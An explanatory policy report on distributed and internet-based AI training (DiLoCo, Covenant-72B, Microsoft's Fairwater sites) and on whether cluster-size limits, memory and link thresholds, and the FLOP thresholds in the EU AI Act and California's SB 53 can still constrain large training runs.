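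Microsoft pays for bandwidth instead, and has given the network 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, some new and some bought years earlier. A rough calculation shows why fibre can be enough. A model with one trillion parameters has a gradient of 2 terabytes at two bytes per entry, or 16,000 gigabits. Two sites that swap gradients within a ten-second step need 1,600 Gbit/s in each direction. That is 16,000 times the speed of a 100 Mbit/s home connection, but one pair of modern optical fibres can carry about ten times the required rate. The distance adds very little delay, because light in glass covers 700 miles in less than six milliseconds.

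Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone has 769,000 H100-equivalents and 636 megawatts of power for its computers. Neither *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* nor Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) names a model that the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites trained together. The Wisconsin site officially opened only in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026), so a run that used both sites in full is unlikely to have started before then. Microsoft also says the network lets it allocate many kinds of work among sites, including reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic training data. Much of that work needs little communication, so a fast link between the two campuses does not prove that they are training one model synchronously.

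Smaller customers can now rent a similar arrangement. The cloud company WhiteFibre sells the chips in two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one cluster, as Lagonsin reported in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026). Twelve strands of dark fibre connect the buildings. Dark fibre is cable that a telecoms company has laid but does not use, so a customer can attach its own equipment and use the full capacity.

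Meta, by contrast, trained its Muse Wonder models on a single campus in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings, connected by miles of fibre to work as a single machine. Meta plans to expand the campus to about one million chips, all working in sync.

Meta's figures also help to judge the case for asynchronous training. The Muse Wonder runs had one interruption for every 47,000 chip-hours, or about one every 28 minutes for a run on 100,000 chips. That is one interruption per 5.4 chip-years, whereas Google assumed one failure per chip-year in its simulations of Decoupled DiLoCo. Meta counted interruptions to a run and Google counted chip failures, so the measures are not identical, but they suggest that real hardware is several times more reliable than Google assumed. That would reduce the advantage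 of independent replicas at any given size, and Meta kept goodput above 85 percent in pre-training without such replicas. But interruptions become more frequent as chips are added. Even at the improved rate that Lee and colleagues report, one per 54,000 chip-hours, a run on a million chips would stop about every three minutes.

### Low-communication training between data centres

Google's 12-billion-parameter run across four US regions is the best-documented case of low-communication pre-training between large data centres. Google presents the method mainly as preparation for larger systems. Douillard calls tight synchronisation "highly effective" for today's best models, but expects it to become a logistical problem for future generations.

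In November 2026 the company Core Automation trained a larger model over a greater distance, with about 32 billion parameters and two sites some 9,000 miles apart, connected at 25 Gbit/s. At two bytes per parameter, a full exchange is 512 gigabits and takes about 20 seconds. A signal takes only about 70 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, so bandwidth is the tighter constraint. If a step takes five seconds, sites that exchanged everything at every step would wait 80 percent of the time. Exchanging every 100 steps would reduce that to about 4 percent.

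The compute used in a training run depends on the number of tokens as well as the size of the model. Pre-training a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token takes about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens. Such a model would need 2.5 trillion tokens to match the training compute of Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter model that contributors trained over the internet.

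These demonstrations are far smaller than the data centres that could use the method. Experiments have found that the compute penalty is small with two to eight sites, so a company that already owns that many large sites has no obvious technical reason to stop at 32 billion parameters. It may prefer to buy fibre and avoid even a small penalty. In reinforcement learning, where the communication is easier, Cognition has already used sites in four countries to train a commercial model, starting from a trillion-parameter model.

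### Why companies spread out

Large companies give electricity as the main reason for training across sites, since each site can use whatever supply is available locally. Russinovich's colleagues at Microsoft say the second site had to be built far from the first because of land and power. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the same pressure exists across the industry, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks between regions. Lagonsin says WhiteFibre's product is a response to limits on power, land and building permits.

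A 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov for Epoch AI considers a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites. That is almost 16 times the power supplied for computing at the Atlanta site. Finding 10 gigawatts in one place would be very difficult, but each site would need only about 435 megawatts on average. Epoch AI has also described the idea as splitting one run into ten blocks of a gigawatt each.

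By late 2026, individual sites were large enough for such a plan. Atlanta has nearly one and a half times the average load that the study requires at each of its 23 sites, not counting power for cooling. Chips are a greater obstacle than spare electricity. At Atlanta's ratio of power to computing capacity, 10 gigawatts would power about 12 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counted 15.7 million in the whole world in December 2025, so a single run would have needed about three-quarters of them. The world's stock is growing, and more efficient chips would change the ratio of power to computing capacity.

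Meta expects to operate on the order of a gigawatt at its New Albany campus, which shows that the limit on a single site is not fixed. Companies that want several gigawatts, or can't get one gigawatt soon enough, therefore have the most reason to spread a run across sites. Companies also have reasons to do so that would remain if power were plentiful. Epoch AI attributes some of Google's and Meta's research on distributed training to wanting to reuse older hardware and tolerate faults, and Cognition wanted chips at short notice.

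### Training over the internet

Groups that train over the internet usually can't afford a large cluster, so they combine hardware from many owners. Some also want to let anyone take part in building a model.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, from late 2024, was an early large run across separate sites. The model had 10 billion parameters and trained on one trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run used at most 112 H100s in 14 nodes, all from approved contributors. The nodes used DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges and sent each number as eight bits. According to Lidin and colleagues, the nodes computed for 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes on the exchange, so the chips were computing 82 percent of the time.

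Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model by Nous Research, used a different method called DeMo, which compresses the updates heavily but sends them at every step. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026 and used SparseLoCo.

The table compares these models with three that Meta and the LLM360 project trained in conventional clusters. Lidin and colleagues tested all six with the same software. The FLOP totals follow the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, and each average is the mean of a model's seven published scores. MMLU, one of the seven tests, consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent.

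| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1.0 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 57.7% | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 49.0% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Cluster | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 61.3% | 41.7% |
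| LLM360 K2 | Cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 69.3% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 70 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 71.3% | 65.6% |

Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests and did no better than guessing on MMLU. Total FLOP is therefore a poor guide to the capability of a model trained over the internet.

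Covenant-72B did much better. It used a little over half the compute of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023, and came close to matching it, scoring higher on two of the seven tests and lower on five. Its average score was about the same as K2's, which used some 14 percent more compute.

These comparisons don't show that training over the internet left performance unharmed, because the models also differed in their training text, tokenisers (the software that splits text into tokens) and training schedules. Most of Covenant-72B's text came from DCLM, a collection of filtered web pages published in 2024, after LLaMA 2. Its training also ended with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality material, more than a quarter of which was examples of instructions and answers. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled", and suspect that data and training recipes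 explain most of the differences, both for and against Covenant-72B.

A controlled test would train the same 72-billion-parameter model on the same text in one cluster. This would take about two weeks on 1,024 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is expensive for a small company but easily affordable for a large one.

Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for INTELLECT-1. On its index of general capability, the model would score about the same as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. However, the Qwen model has less than a sixth as many parameters. Developers who put that much compute into a small model accept some loss of quality because the model is cheaper to run. With equally good data and methods, INTELLECT-1 should probably have scored higher.

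### Who took part in Covenant-72B

At most 20 contributors could take part in any one update, and on average 17 did. At least 70 took part at some point during the run. Participation was lower than the organisers had planned, so they had to lengthen the training schedule to reach the intended number of tokens.

Each contributor also needed at least eight B200s, more computing hardware than an ordinary household has. A B200 is an Nvidia chip about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so eight of them equal about 18 H100s, slightly more than the amount Scher and colleagues valued at $500,000 in 2025. Twenty such contributors together have about 360 H100-equivalents. The Atlanta site has more than 2,000 times as many, and at 40 percent of its 16-bit speed it could perform all the operations of the Covenant-72B run in less than half an hour.

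The run took much longer. With 17 contributors, each round of 30 steps covered about 200 million tokens, so 1.1 trillion tokens required about 5,500 rounds. At a little over 21 minutes per round, those rounds would take about 80 days without interruptions.

Contributors spent 94.5 percent of that time computing and the rest exchanging updates. That is impressive for training over the internet, and much better than INTELLECT-1's 82 percent, but it measures only how much of the time the chips were computing, not how fast. Judging by the tokens processed in each round, the chips performed useful operations at roughly a quarter of their maximum 16-bit speed while computing, which is less than a large developer would usually expect.

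Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, so the organisers needed a way to reject useless or dishonest work. Their system, Gauntlet, takes a sample of the submitted updates, measures the model's error on a small amount of text before and after applying each one, and favours those that reduce the error most. To catch participants who copy others, it also checks whether an update improves the model more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, as it should if the participant trained on the assigned text. Contributors earn rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for computing work.

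Although the chips had scattered owners, the run still depended on a single conventional company. Contributors uploaded all their updates to storage at Cloudflare, a large American internet firm, and downloaded one another's from there rather than exchanging them directly.

Much smaller machines have so far been more useful for reinforcement learning. In Pluralis's run, 14 Macs in four countries generated attempts at questions about biomedical research. The model learned to search a collection of papers for the answers, and its success rate on new questions rose from 29 to 63 percent. This improvement is far larger than INTELLECT-2's, but it was on one narrow task and from a much weaker starting point.

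### Can internet runs catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs had grown fivefold a year, but the largest were still about 1,000 times bigger than the largest internet runs. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in mid-2031.

Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last so long, because contributors would have to assemble enormous amounts of hardware. It used two earlier projects to estimate how much they could gather. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A network of that size could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has attracted equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale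 AI data centre, which could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

On this basis, Epoch AI estimates that internet runs could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they did in 2025, and expects the rapid growth to last another three to six years. The second estimate doesn't follow from the first, because at 20-fold a year, runs would grow 50-fold in 16 months and 5,000-fold in less than three years. If the estimate of available hardware is right, growth will therefore slow before internet runs reach the frontier, which strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion that they won't catch up this decade. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), internet runs will probably never match frontier runs, though the gap may narrow.

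Covenant-72B suggests that growth may already have slowed. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, released about 15 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, only enough to keep pace with frontier runs. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet runs of 2025 used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than Covenant-72B. To continue the 20-fold trend from that figure, a run would need about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, 25 times as much as Covenant-72B used.

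The network behind Covenant-72B was also smaller than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI estimated its speed at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre's. The token counts and times that Lidin and colleagues report imply an average of only about 7 × 10^16, more than 4,000 times less than the data centre's.

Frontier companies have little reason to train over the internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. But internet runs can matter for regulation without matching the frontier, because they can grow past a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI points out that such projects limit which models a government can control if enforcement relies on finding large data centres. Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training, and 48 times the amount at which they would require permission. Even with fivefold growth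 a year, an internet run would pass the threshold for a ban about half a year after Covenant-72B.

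## Does a limit on cluster size still prevent a large run?

In March 2025 Clark warned in *Import AI 404* that training a 70-billion-parameter model across about ten data centres might invalidate many tools of AI policy, including the monitoring of large amounts of computing power. He added that nobody had done it yet. A year later, up to 20 contributors at a time had trained Covenant-72B in roughly this way. But one ordinary cluster could repeat that run in two weeks, so it doesn't show whether a cluster-size limit would stop a frontier run. That depends mostly on how low the limit is, because a lower limit splits the run into more parts.

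### One run under three limits

A run that occupies a single cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days uses 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit speed. The same run would need four clusters under a limit of 25,000 H100-equivalents, the lowest reading of the threshold in Executive Order 14110. It would need 100 clusters under a limit of 1,000, and 6,250 under the limit of 16 proposed by Scher and colleagues.

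The table assumes that the law counts each site as a separate cluster. Under the treaty, sites that work together count as one cluster, so in that case the table shows what would be technically possible if nobody discovered that the sites were connected.

| Limit, in H100-equivalents | Parts | Compute penalty | Time to match the single cluster with the same chips | Equivalent single-cluster run, if training stops after 100 days |
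|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 4 | 1.06 to 1.11 | 106 to 111 days | 3.1 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.4 to 3.9 | 240 to 390 days | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 16 | 6,250 | 5.5 to 12 | 550 to 1,200 days | 2.8 to 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The evidence gets weaker as the limit gets stricter. For a run split into four parts, the penalty comes from measurements by Charles and colleagues, extrapolated only to larger models. For 100 parts, the low end of the penalty comes from small models that Belilovsky and colleagues trained on 96 replicas with the best available optimiser, and the high end comes from Rahman's formula.

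Every estimate of the penalty for 6,250 parts is an extrapolation, and the true penalty could be much higher. Epoch AI's rule gives 5.5, and the single formula Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo results gives about 8. Rahman's model gives 12 for somewhat fewer sites, including the waste from models that are too small.

Rahman finds that under registration thresholds based on computing speed alone, large training runs remain feasible but cost more. The example is consistent with this, since even with a penalty of 12, the run split into 6,250 parts would match a single-cluster run of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 28 times the treaty's ceiling.

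### Training for longer or adding chips

A developer can make up for the penalty by training for longer, but only to a point. A rival who starts later can use better chips, better algorithms and a larger budget, and will eventually overtake a slow run. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run that makes sense:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H, g_S and g_I are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, the efficiency of training algorithms by a factor of 3, and spending on the largest runs by a factor of 3.5. The natural logarithms of these factors sum to 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or about four and a half months.

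The developer in the example can easily fit in the six to 11 extra days needed under the limit of 25,000, but not the 240 days or more needed under the limit of 1,000. A strict treaty would relax this constraint by slowing everyone else's progress, which would make very long runs worthwhile. Rahman assumes that under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, hardware would still improve by 6 percent a year and software by 50 percent, while spending would grow by 3 percent. These assumptions raise T to about two years.

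The developer could also add chips, but a cluster-size limit would require spreading them across more sites, which raises the penalty again. Epoch AI's rule is equivalent to a penalty of M^0.195, where M is the number of sites. To match the single cluster in 100 days under a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents per site, the developer needs M × 1,000 = 100,000 × M^0.195. That works out to about 305 sites, with 305,000 H100-equivalents in total.

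The same calculation for the limit of 16 gives about 52,000 sites and 830,000 H100-equivalents. At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips would cost $26 billion instead of $3 billion. A developer with that much money would have little reason to train this way unless it couldn't use any larger cluster.

### Large developers and small owners

A loose limit would do little to hinder the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* predicts that developers will probably build data centres of several gigawatts before they spread single runs across sites, so a limit of 25,000 would change their plans. But many of them already own several large sites, and a penalty of 6 to 11 percent is small compared with the yearly growth in their budgets. The government would learn from the limit where the big clusters are, which was the purpose of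 the American reporting rules, but it would not slow the runs much.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of around 5,000 chips each might jointly carry out a large run. They concluded that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Twenty such groups would be enough for the run in the example, with a penalty of about 1.8 by Epoch AI's rule.

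A strict limit imposes much larger costs on the developer, but it also affects people who have no plans for a large run. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because very few individuals own that much hardware. Companies and universities are more likely to own it, since a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips exceeds the limit. A laboratory with one such server might have to hand it over to a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, since many organisations already rent their computing from a distant data centre.

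The burden would grow if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues note that if the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the limit on cluster size must fall threefold each year too to give the same assurance. A limit of 16 H100s would drop to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

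Tightening the limit also has diminishing returns. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible later threshold. Halving the limit doubles the number of sites inspectors have to find, but it raises the penalty by only about 14 percent under Epoch AI's rule, or 18 percent under the formula fitted by Charles and colleagues. Neither figure includes the effect of less memory at each site, which can matter more.

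### A second threshold, on memory

Chips differ in how much memory they have relative to their speed. A rule based only on speed therefore lets some sites hold much larger models than others. Executive Order 14110, the rule proposed in 2024 and the first version of the treaty all had this gap.

MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, announced a fix to the treaty in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The treaty now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s, however slow its chips are. It had always prohibited separate groups of chips from training a forbidden model together, but, in the post's words, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". Inspectors can check a memory threshold by identifying and counting chips.

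Each site in DiLoCo has to hold a full replica of the model, so its memory limits the size of the model it can train. At 12 bytes per parameter, 1,000 H100s can hold a model with more than six trillion parameters, so memory is no obstacle under a limit of 1,000, but it is one of the main obstacles under a limit of 16. Rahman estimates that the memory threshold cuts the largest model an unregistered site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

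Under the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, the ideal model for a run of 10^25 FLOP has about 290 billion parameters and trains on 5.8 trillion tokens. A model with 240 billion parameters would train on 29 tokens per parameter, which is close to the ideal. A model with 91 billion parameters would need 18 trillion tokens to use the same compute, or about 200 per parameter. At ten times the ideal ratio, nearly half the compute is wasted, according to Rahman's model. Splitting each replica among several sites would avoid this waste but cause other losses.

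Rahman estimates that under the memory threshold, a developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50 percent more. The cost rises less than the number of sites because each site can hold fewer chips. MIRI's earlier post said that the cost would nearly double. Both figures come from the same simulator, so the difference between them is a fair sign of how uncertain they are.

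An extra 50 percent would not deter a government or large company determined to train the model. The larger number of sites may matter more, because every site needs equipment, premises and technicians, and anyone involved could report it. Rahman rates the threshold as moderately effective against both states and private groups, and says it makes such runs more expensive and complicated but not impossible.

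Rahman also thinks the burden on others is low, since workstations with four to eight chips and standard servers with eight H100s stay below the threshold of 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Rahman says a cluster usually needs at least 17 AI chips to be covered. This is true of the H100, which has 80 gigabytes, but Nvidia's GH200 has up to 144 gigabytes, so nine of them can exceed the threshold. As chips gain memory, the threshold will cover smaller clusters unless somebody raises it.

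### Limits on the links between groups of chips

Governments could also let owners keep large numbers of chips in one place but restrict the traffic between them. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a version of this called "fixed set". Chips in a small, predefined group, or pod, can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a looser alternative without predefined pods, in which an adjustable cap limits how many chips can be linked or their total bandwidth.

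Scher and Thiergart give the example of a pod of 128 chips with fast links to each other and an external link that can carry the text of questions and answers but not gradients. The owner could still serve customers, because each pod would answer their questions from its own copy of the model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the external traffic that training and inference require for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A pod that sends and receives that much in every ten-second training step needs roughly 260 gigabytes per second (GB/s). For inference, they assume that each chip in a 72-chip pod produces 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, the text amounts to 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s). Conventional training therefore needs well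 over 100,000 times as much external traffic as inference.

Link limits apply to chips in known facilities, where an inspector can examine the cables. They can stop a declared inference centre from joining a training run, but they have no effect on undeclared chips. A cap on everyone's internet speed is a different measure, which Rahman rejects as an extreme burden on the public.

### The prototype of July 2026

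Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Scher, built a small working version in a research programme. They used four Nvidia A100 chips in two servers connected at 100 Gbit/s, and installed software on each server to record how much data that server sent and received.

Conventional training moved 2 to 3 GB/s between the nodes for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and for a small mixture-of-experts model. Answering text questions with a 70-billion-parameter model used only about 10 kilobytes per second (KB/s). Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested image and video generation, because these files are much larger than text. Image generation peaked at 700 KB/s. Video generation produced less traffic because the chips computed for longer before each file was ready. A threshold of 1 MB/s separated all of these uses from training.

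They then trained the Llama model with DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the nodes fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes. The monitor still flagged the run, because DiLoCo makes exchanges less frequent without making them smaller. The link was quiet for long periods and then carried bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, far above the threshold.

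A hard cap at the same level would have both revealed the run and slowed it. The pseudo-gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and would take almost four and a half hours to send at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect that a reasonable limit could slow prohibited training by a factor of about 100, which would be too much for a developer to make up by waiting longer.

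The limit has this result because it is so strict. One megabyte per second is 8 Mbit/s, less than a tenth of the speed of the home connection in the earlier examples. The treaty's definition of a cluster uses 25 Gbit/s, about 3,000 times as much. According to MIRI, the drafters wanted a figure below the speed of AI networks but above that of almost any internet connection outside a data centre. DiLoCo's bursts in the prototype would have stayed well below 25 Gbit/s.

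### How well would link limits hold up?

The test used the original form of DiLoCo, not the newer methods that also compress each message. For a rough comparison, each contributor to the Covenant-72B run uploaded about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, an average of 1.6 MB/s, and with 20 contributors, each downloaded about 30 MB/s. Both rates are above the threshold, though the upload rate only slightly. Exchanging less often would lower both, but very long intervals harmed the larger models in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that better methods may eventually bring training below the limit.

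Regulators may also be unable to keep the limit as low as 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a pod of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 needs 1.4 MB/s for legitimate answers. Image generation came close to the limit on only four chips, and loading a model onto the chips exceeded it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest adjusting limits to each operator's work and making exceptions for loading, but each allowance would bring permitted traffic closer to the amount that compressed training uses.

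The prototype was also far smaller than a commercial system. Its models fitted on one or two chips, while large services often spread one copy of a model over dozens of chips in many servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test the everyday experiments that take up much of a laboratory's computing time, or other uses of AI chips, such as weather simulation. They are fairly confident in the basic result but less so in the details.

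Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem, because most of the work is inference. INTELLECT-2, for example, sent out a 62-gigabyte model about every 22 minutes, or 47 MB/s on average, which a monitor would easily notice. Sending only the weights that have changed, as developers began to do in 2026, reduces this more than a hundredfold, to less than 0.5 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, and say that link limits may not work against it or against LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights and so exchanges much less data. A link limit also can't prevent training that fits within one pod.

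Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install the software version in a couple of weeks. It reveals little about the owner's work because it records the amount of traffic, not the content. However, it runs on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily falsify the measurements. It suits companies that want to demonstrate good faith, while a treaty between rivals would need equipment that the owner can't alter.

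Scher and colleagues expect that developing chip controls that could withstand a capable state would take another two to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, finds that most of those ready for use offer monitoring or administrative enforcement, while several of those most needed for treaty verification, such as on-chip metering and hardware off-switches, are still at the research stage.

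### Delay and cost

A cluster-size limit can be worth having even if it only delays large training runs. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a compute penalty can be expressed as a delay. A developer under the limit of 25,000 would fall two to three and a half weeks behind an unrestricted rival with the same number of chips. The delay would be six to ten months under the limit of 1,000, and roughly 13 to 18 months under the limit of 16.

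If a treaty stopped the growth of training runs everywhere, developers would overcome the penalty mainly through better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, as they have recently, they would make up for a 5.5- to 12-fold penalty in about two years. At the 50 percent a year that Rahman assumes under the treaty, this would take four to six years. Much of the delay from a cluster-size limit therefore depends on the restrictions on research.

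The extra cost also reduces the number of organisations that could attempt a large run. Epoch AI argues that governments can regulate frontier models fairly easily as long as only a handful of the biggest companies can train them economically. Under a strict limit, a company that gave up its large clusters would be in much the same position as the groups that train over the internet, and would have to equip and staff thousands of sites.

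This argument is weakest for governments, which can pay more, wait longer and stop their own employees from talking to foreign inspectors. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but not against states. A delay of four to six years is also much shorter than the halt Scher and colleagues want, which could last for decades. In their treaty, the limit of 16 supports a ban on the training runs.

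## Do limits on individual training runs survive?

A cap on individual training runs counts all the FLOP that go into one model, so a developer who spreads a forbidden run over ten cities still breaks it. But the developer is less likely to get caught, since each site may look like an ordinary data centre.

The European Union and California impose legal duties on developers of large training runs, while the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban such runs. Enforcing a ban would require counting FLOP in much the same way as these laws do, so they are a useful test of whether anyone can define and measure a run spread across several sites.

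### How the EU and California count FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, this threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, wherever the chips are. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market, then has to evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

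Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material produced by a model). They may choose how to estimate the total, and the guidelines describe two methods. One multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their maximum speed and the share of that speed in use. The other estimates six FLOP per parameter per training token, which requires no information about the chips or their location. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

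California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the statutory text on the legal website Counsel Stack, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies. This definition doesn't mention location either.

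| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has duties | The provider | The developer, but most duties require annual revenue above $500 million |
| Who receives reports | European Commission | California Office of Emergency Services |
| Notice of a large run | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold | None |
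| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. But the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

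### Ten sites training one model

Suppose ten sites train one model with DiLoCo for 100 days, each using 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit speed, each site needs about 2,900 H100s and 3.5 megawatts. The total is 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the European threshold and equal to the Californian one. The Californian law covers only models above its threshold, but any later fine-tuning by the developer would take this model over it. If the laws counted each site separately, neither would apply to any of them.

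If one company runs all ten sites, it is clear who has to report. The company has to estimate the total before it starts the main pre-training run, and notify the Commission. According to Mayer Brown (2025), California's law requires certain developers to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, and send risk assessments and reports of critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. If the company rents the sites, their owners have no duty under these provisions to report the run. Both laws therefore depend on the developer to declare its own total.

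A regulator who suspects that the company has not disclosed the run must show that the ten sites trained the same model. Training code and logs would be strong evidence. So would saved copies of the model, because sites training the same model have identical weights just after an exchange, while sites doing unrelated runs would not. Contracts and cloud bills could show that the sites had the same customer.

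Network records could help too. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP trains a model with about 910 billion parameters. Each site would send about 460 gigabytes at every exchange if it used four-bit numbers, or about 25 gigabytes with the compression that Covenant-72B used. A site training a model on its own would have no reason to exchange so much data with nine others.

But the regulator first has to know which sites to compare. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to find a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents without much trouble, but are unsure whether they would find one of 1,000. This run would put 29,000 H100-equivalents at a single site, or between 1,000 and 10,000 at each of the ten sites. Records of who owns the chips would narrow the search.

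### Compute structuring

Compute structuring means dividing a training run into smaller jobs to avoid oversight. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares it to splitting a large bank transaction to stay below the amount that banks must report. A developer can run the jobs one after another, passing a partly trained model from one cloud account to the next, which has always been possible but is slow. A developer can also train in several accounts at once, which low-communication training makes much more practical.

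Seferis and Fist argue that authorities could probably detect both. They expect fewer than ten cloud companies to be able to host frontier training. These companies already record how much computing each customer uses, and they could check customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body. That body could add up jobs that seem to belong together. It would sometimes investigate innocent customers, but Seferis and Fist consider this acceptable because so few customers can pay for a frontier run. They would also accept a system that misses some runs, as long as an evader would take three years or more and fall far behind.

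Nobody has tried this design on real frontier workloads, and it requires cooperation that barely exists. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that cloud companies only partly share such information, and that the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Kryś and colleagues are more pessimistic. They expect detection to be difficult unless cloud companies share information, think developers could probably disguise their communication patterns, and warn that work on identity checks and monitoring is too slow.

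The proposal also covers only rented chips, since a company or state that owns its sites doesn't appear in a cloud company's customer records. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the separate jobs could train with almost no communication. They considered this unlikely at the frontier, partly because the experiments they cite involved models of at most one billion parameters. Covenant-72B is 72 times that size, though its contributors still had to exchange gigabytes of data in every round.

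### Distributed and decentralised training

What a regulator can do about a scattered training run depends on whether anyone is in charge of it. Kryś and colleagues therefore distinguish distributed training, in which a central organisation coordinates several distant sites, from decentralised training, in which a community provides the chips and nobody coordinates the work centrally. Both use the same technical methods.

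Some frontier models have already been trained this way. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models that used more than one data centre. The developers are well known, so a government could order them to stop such a run.

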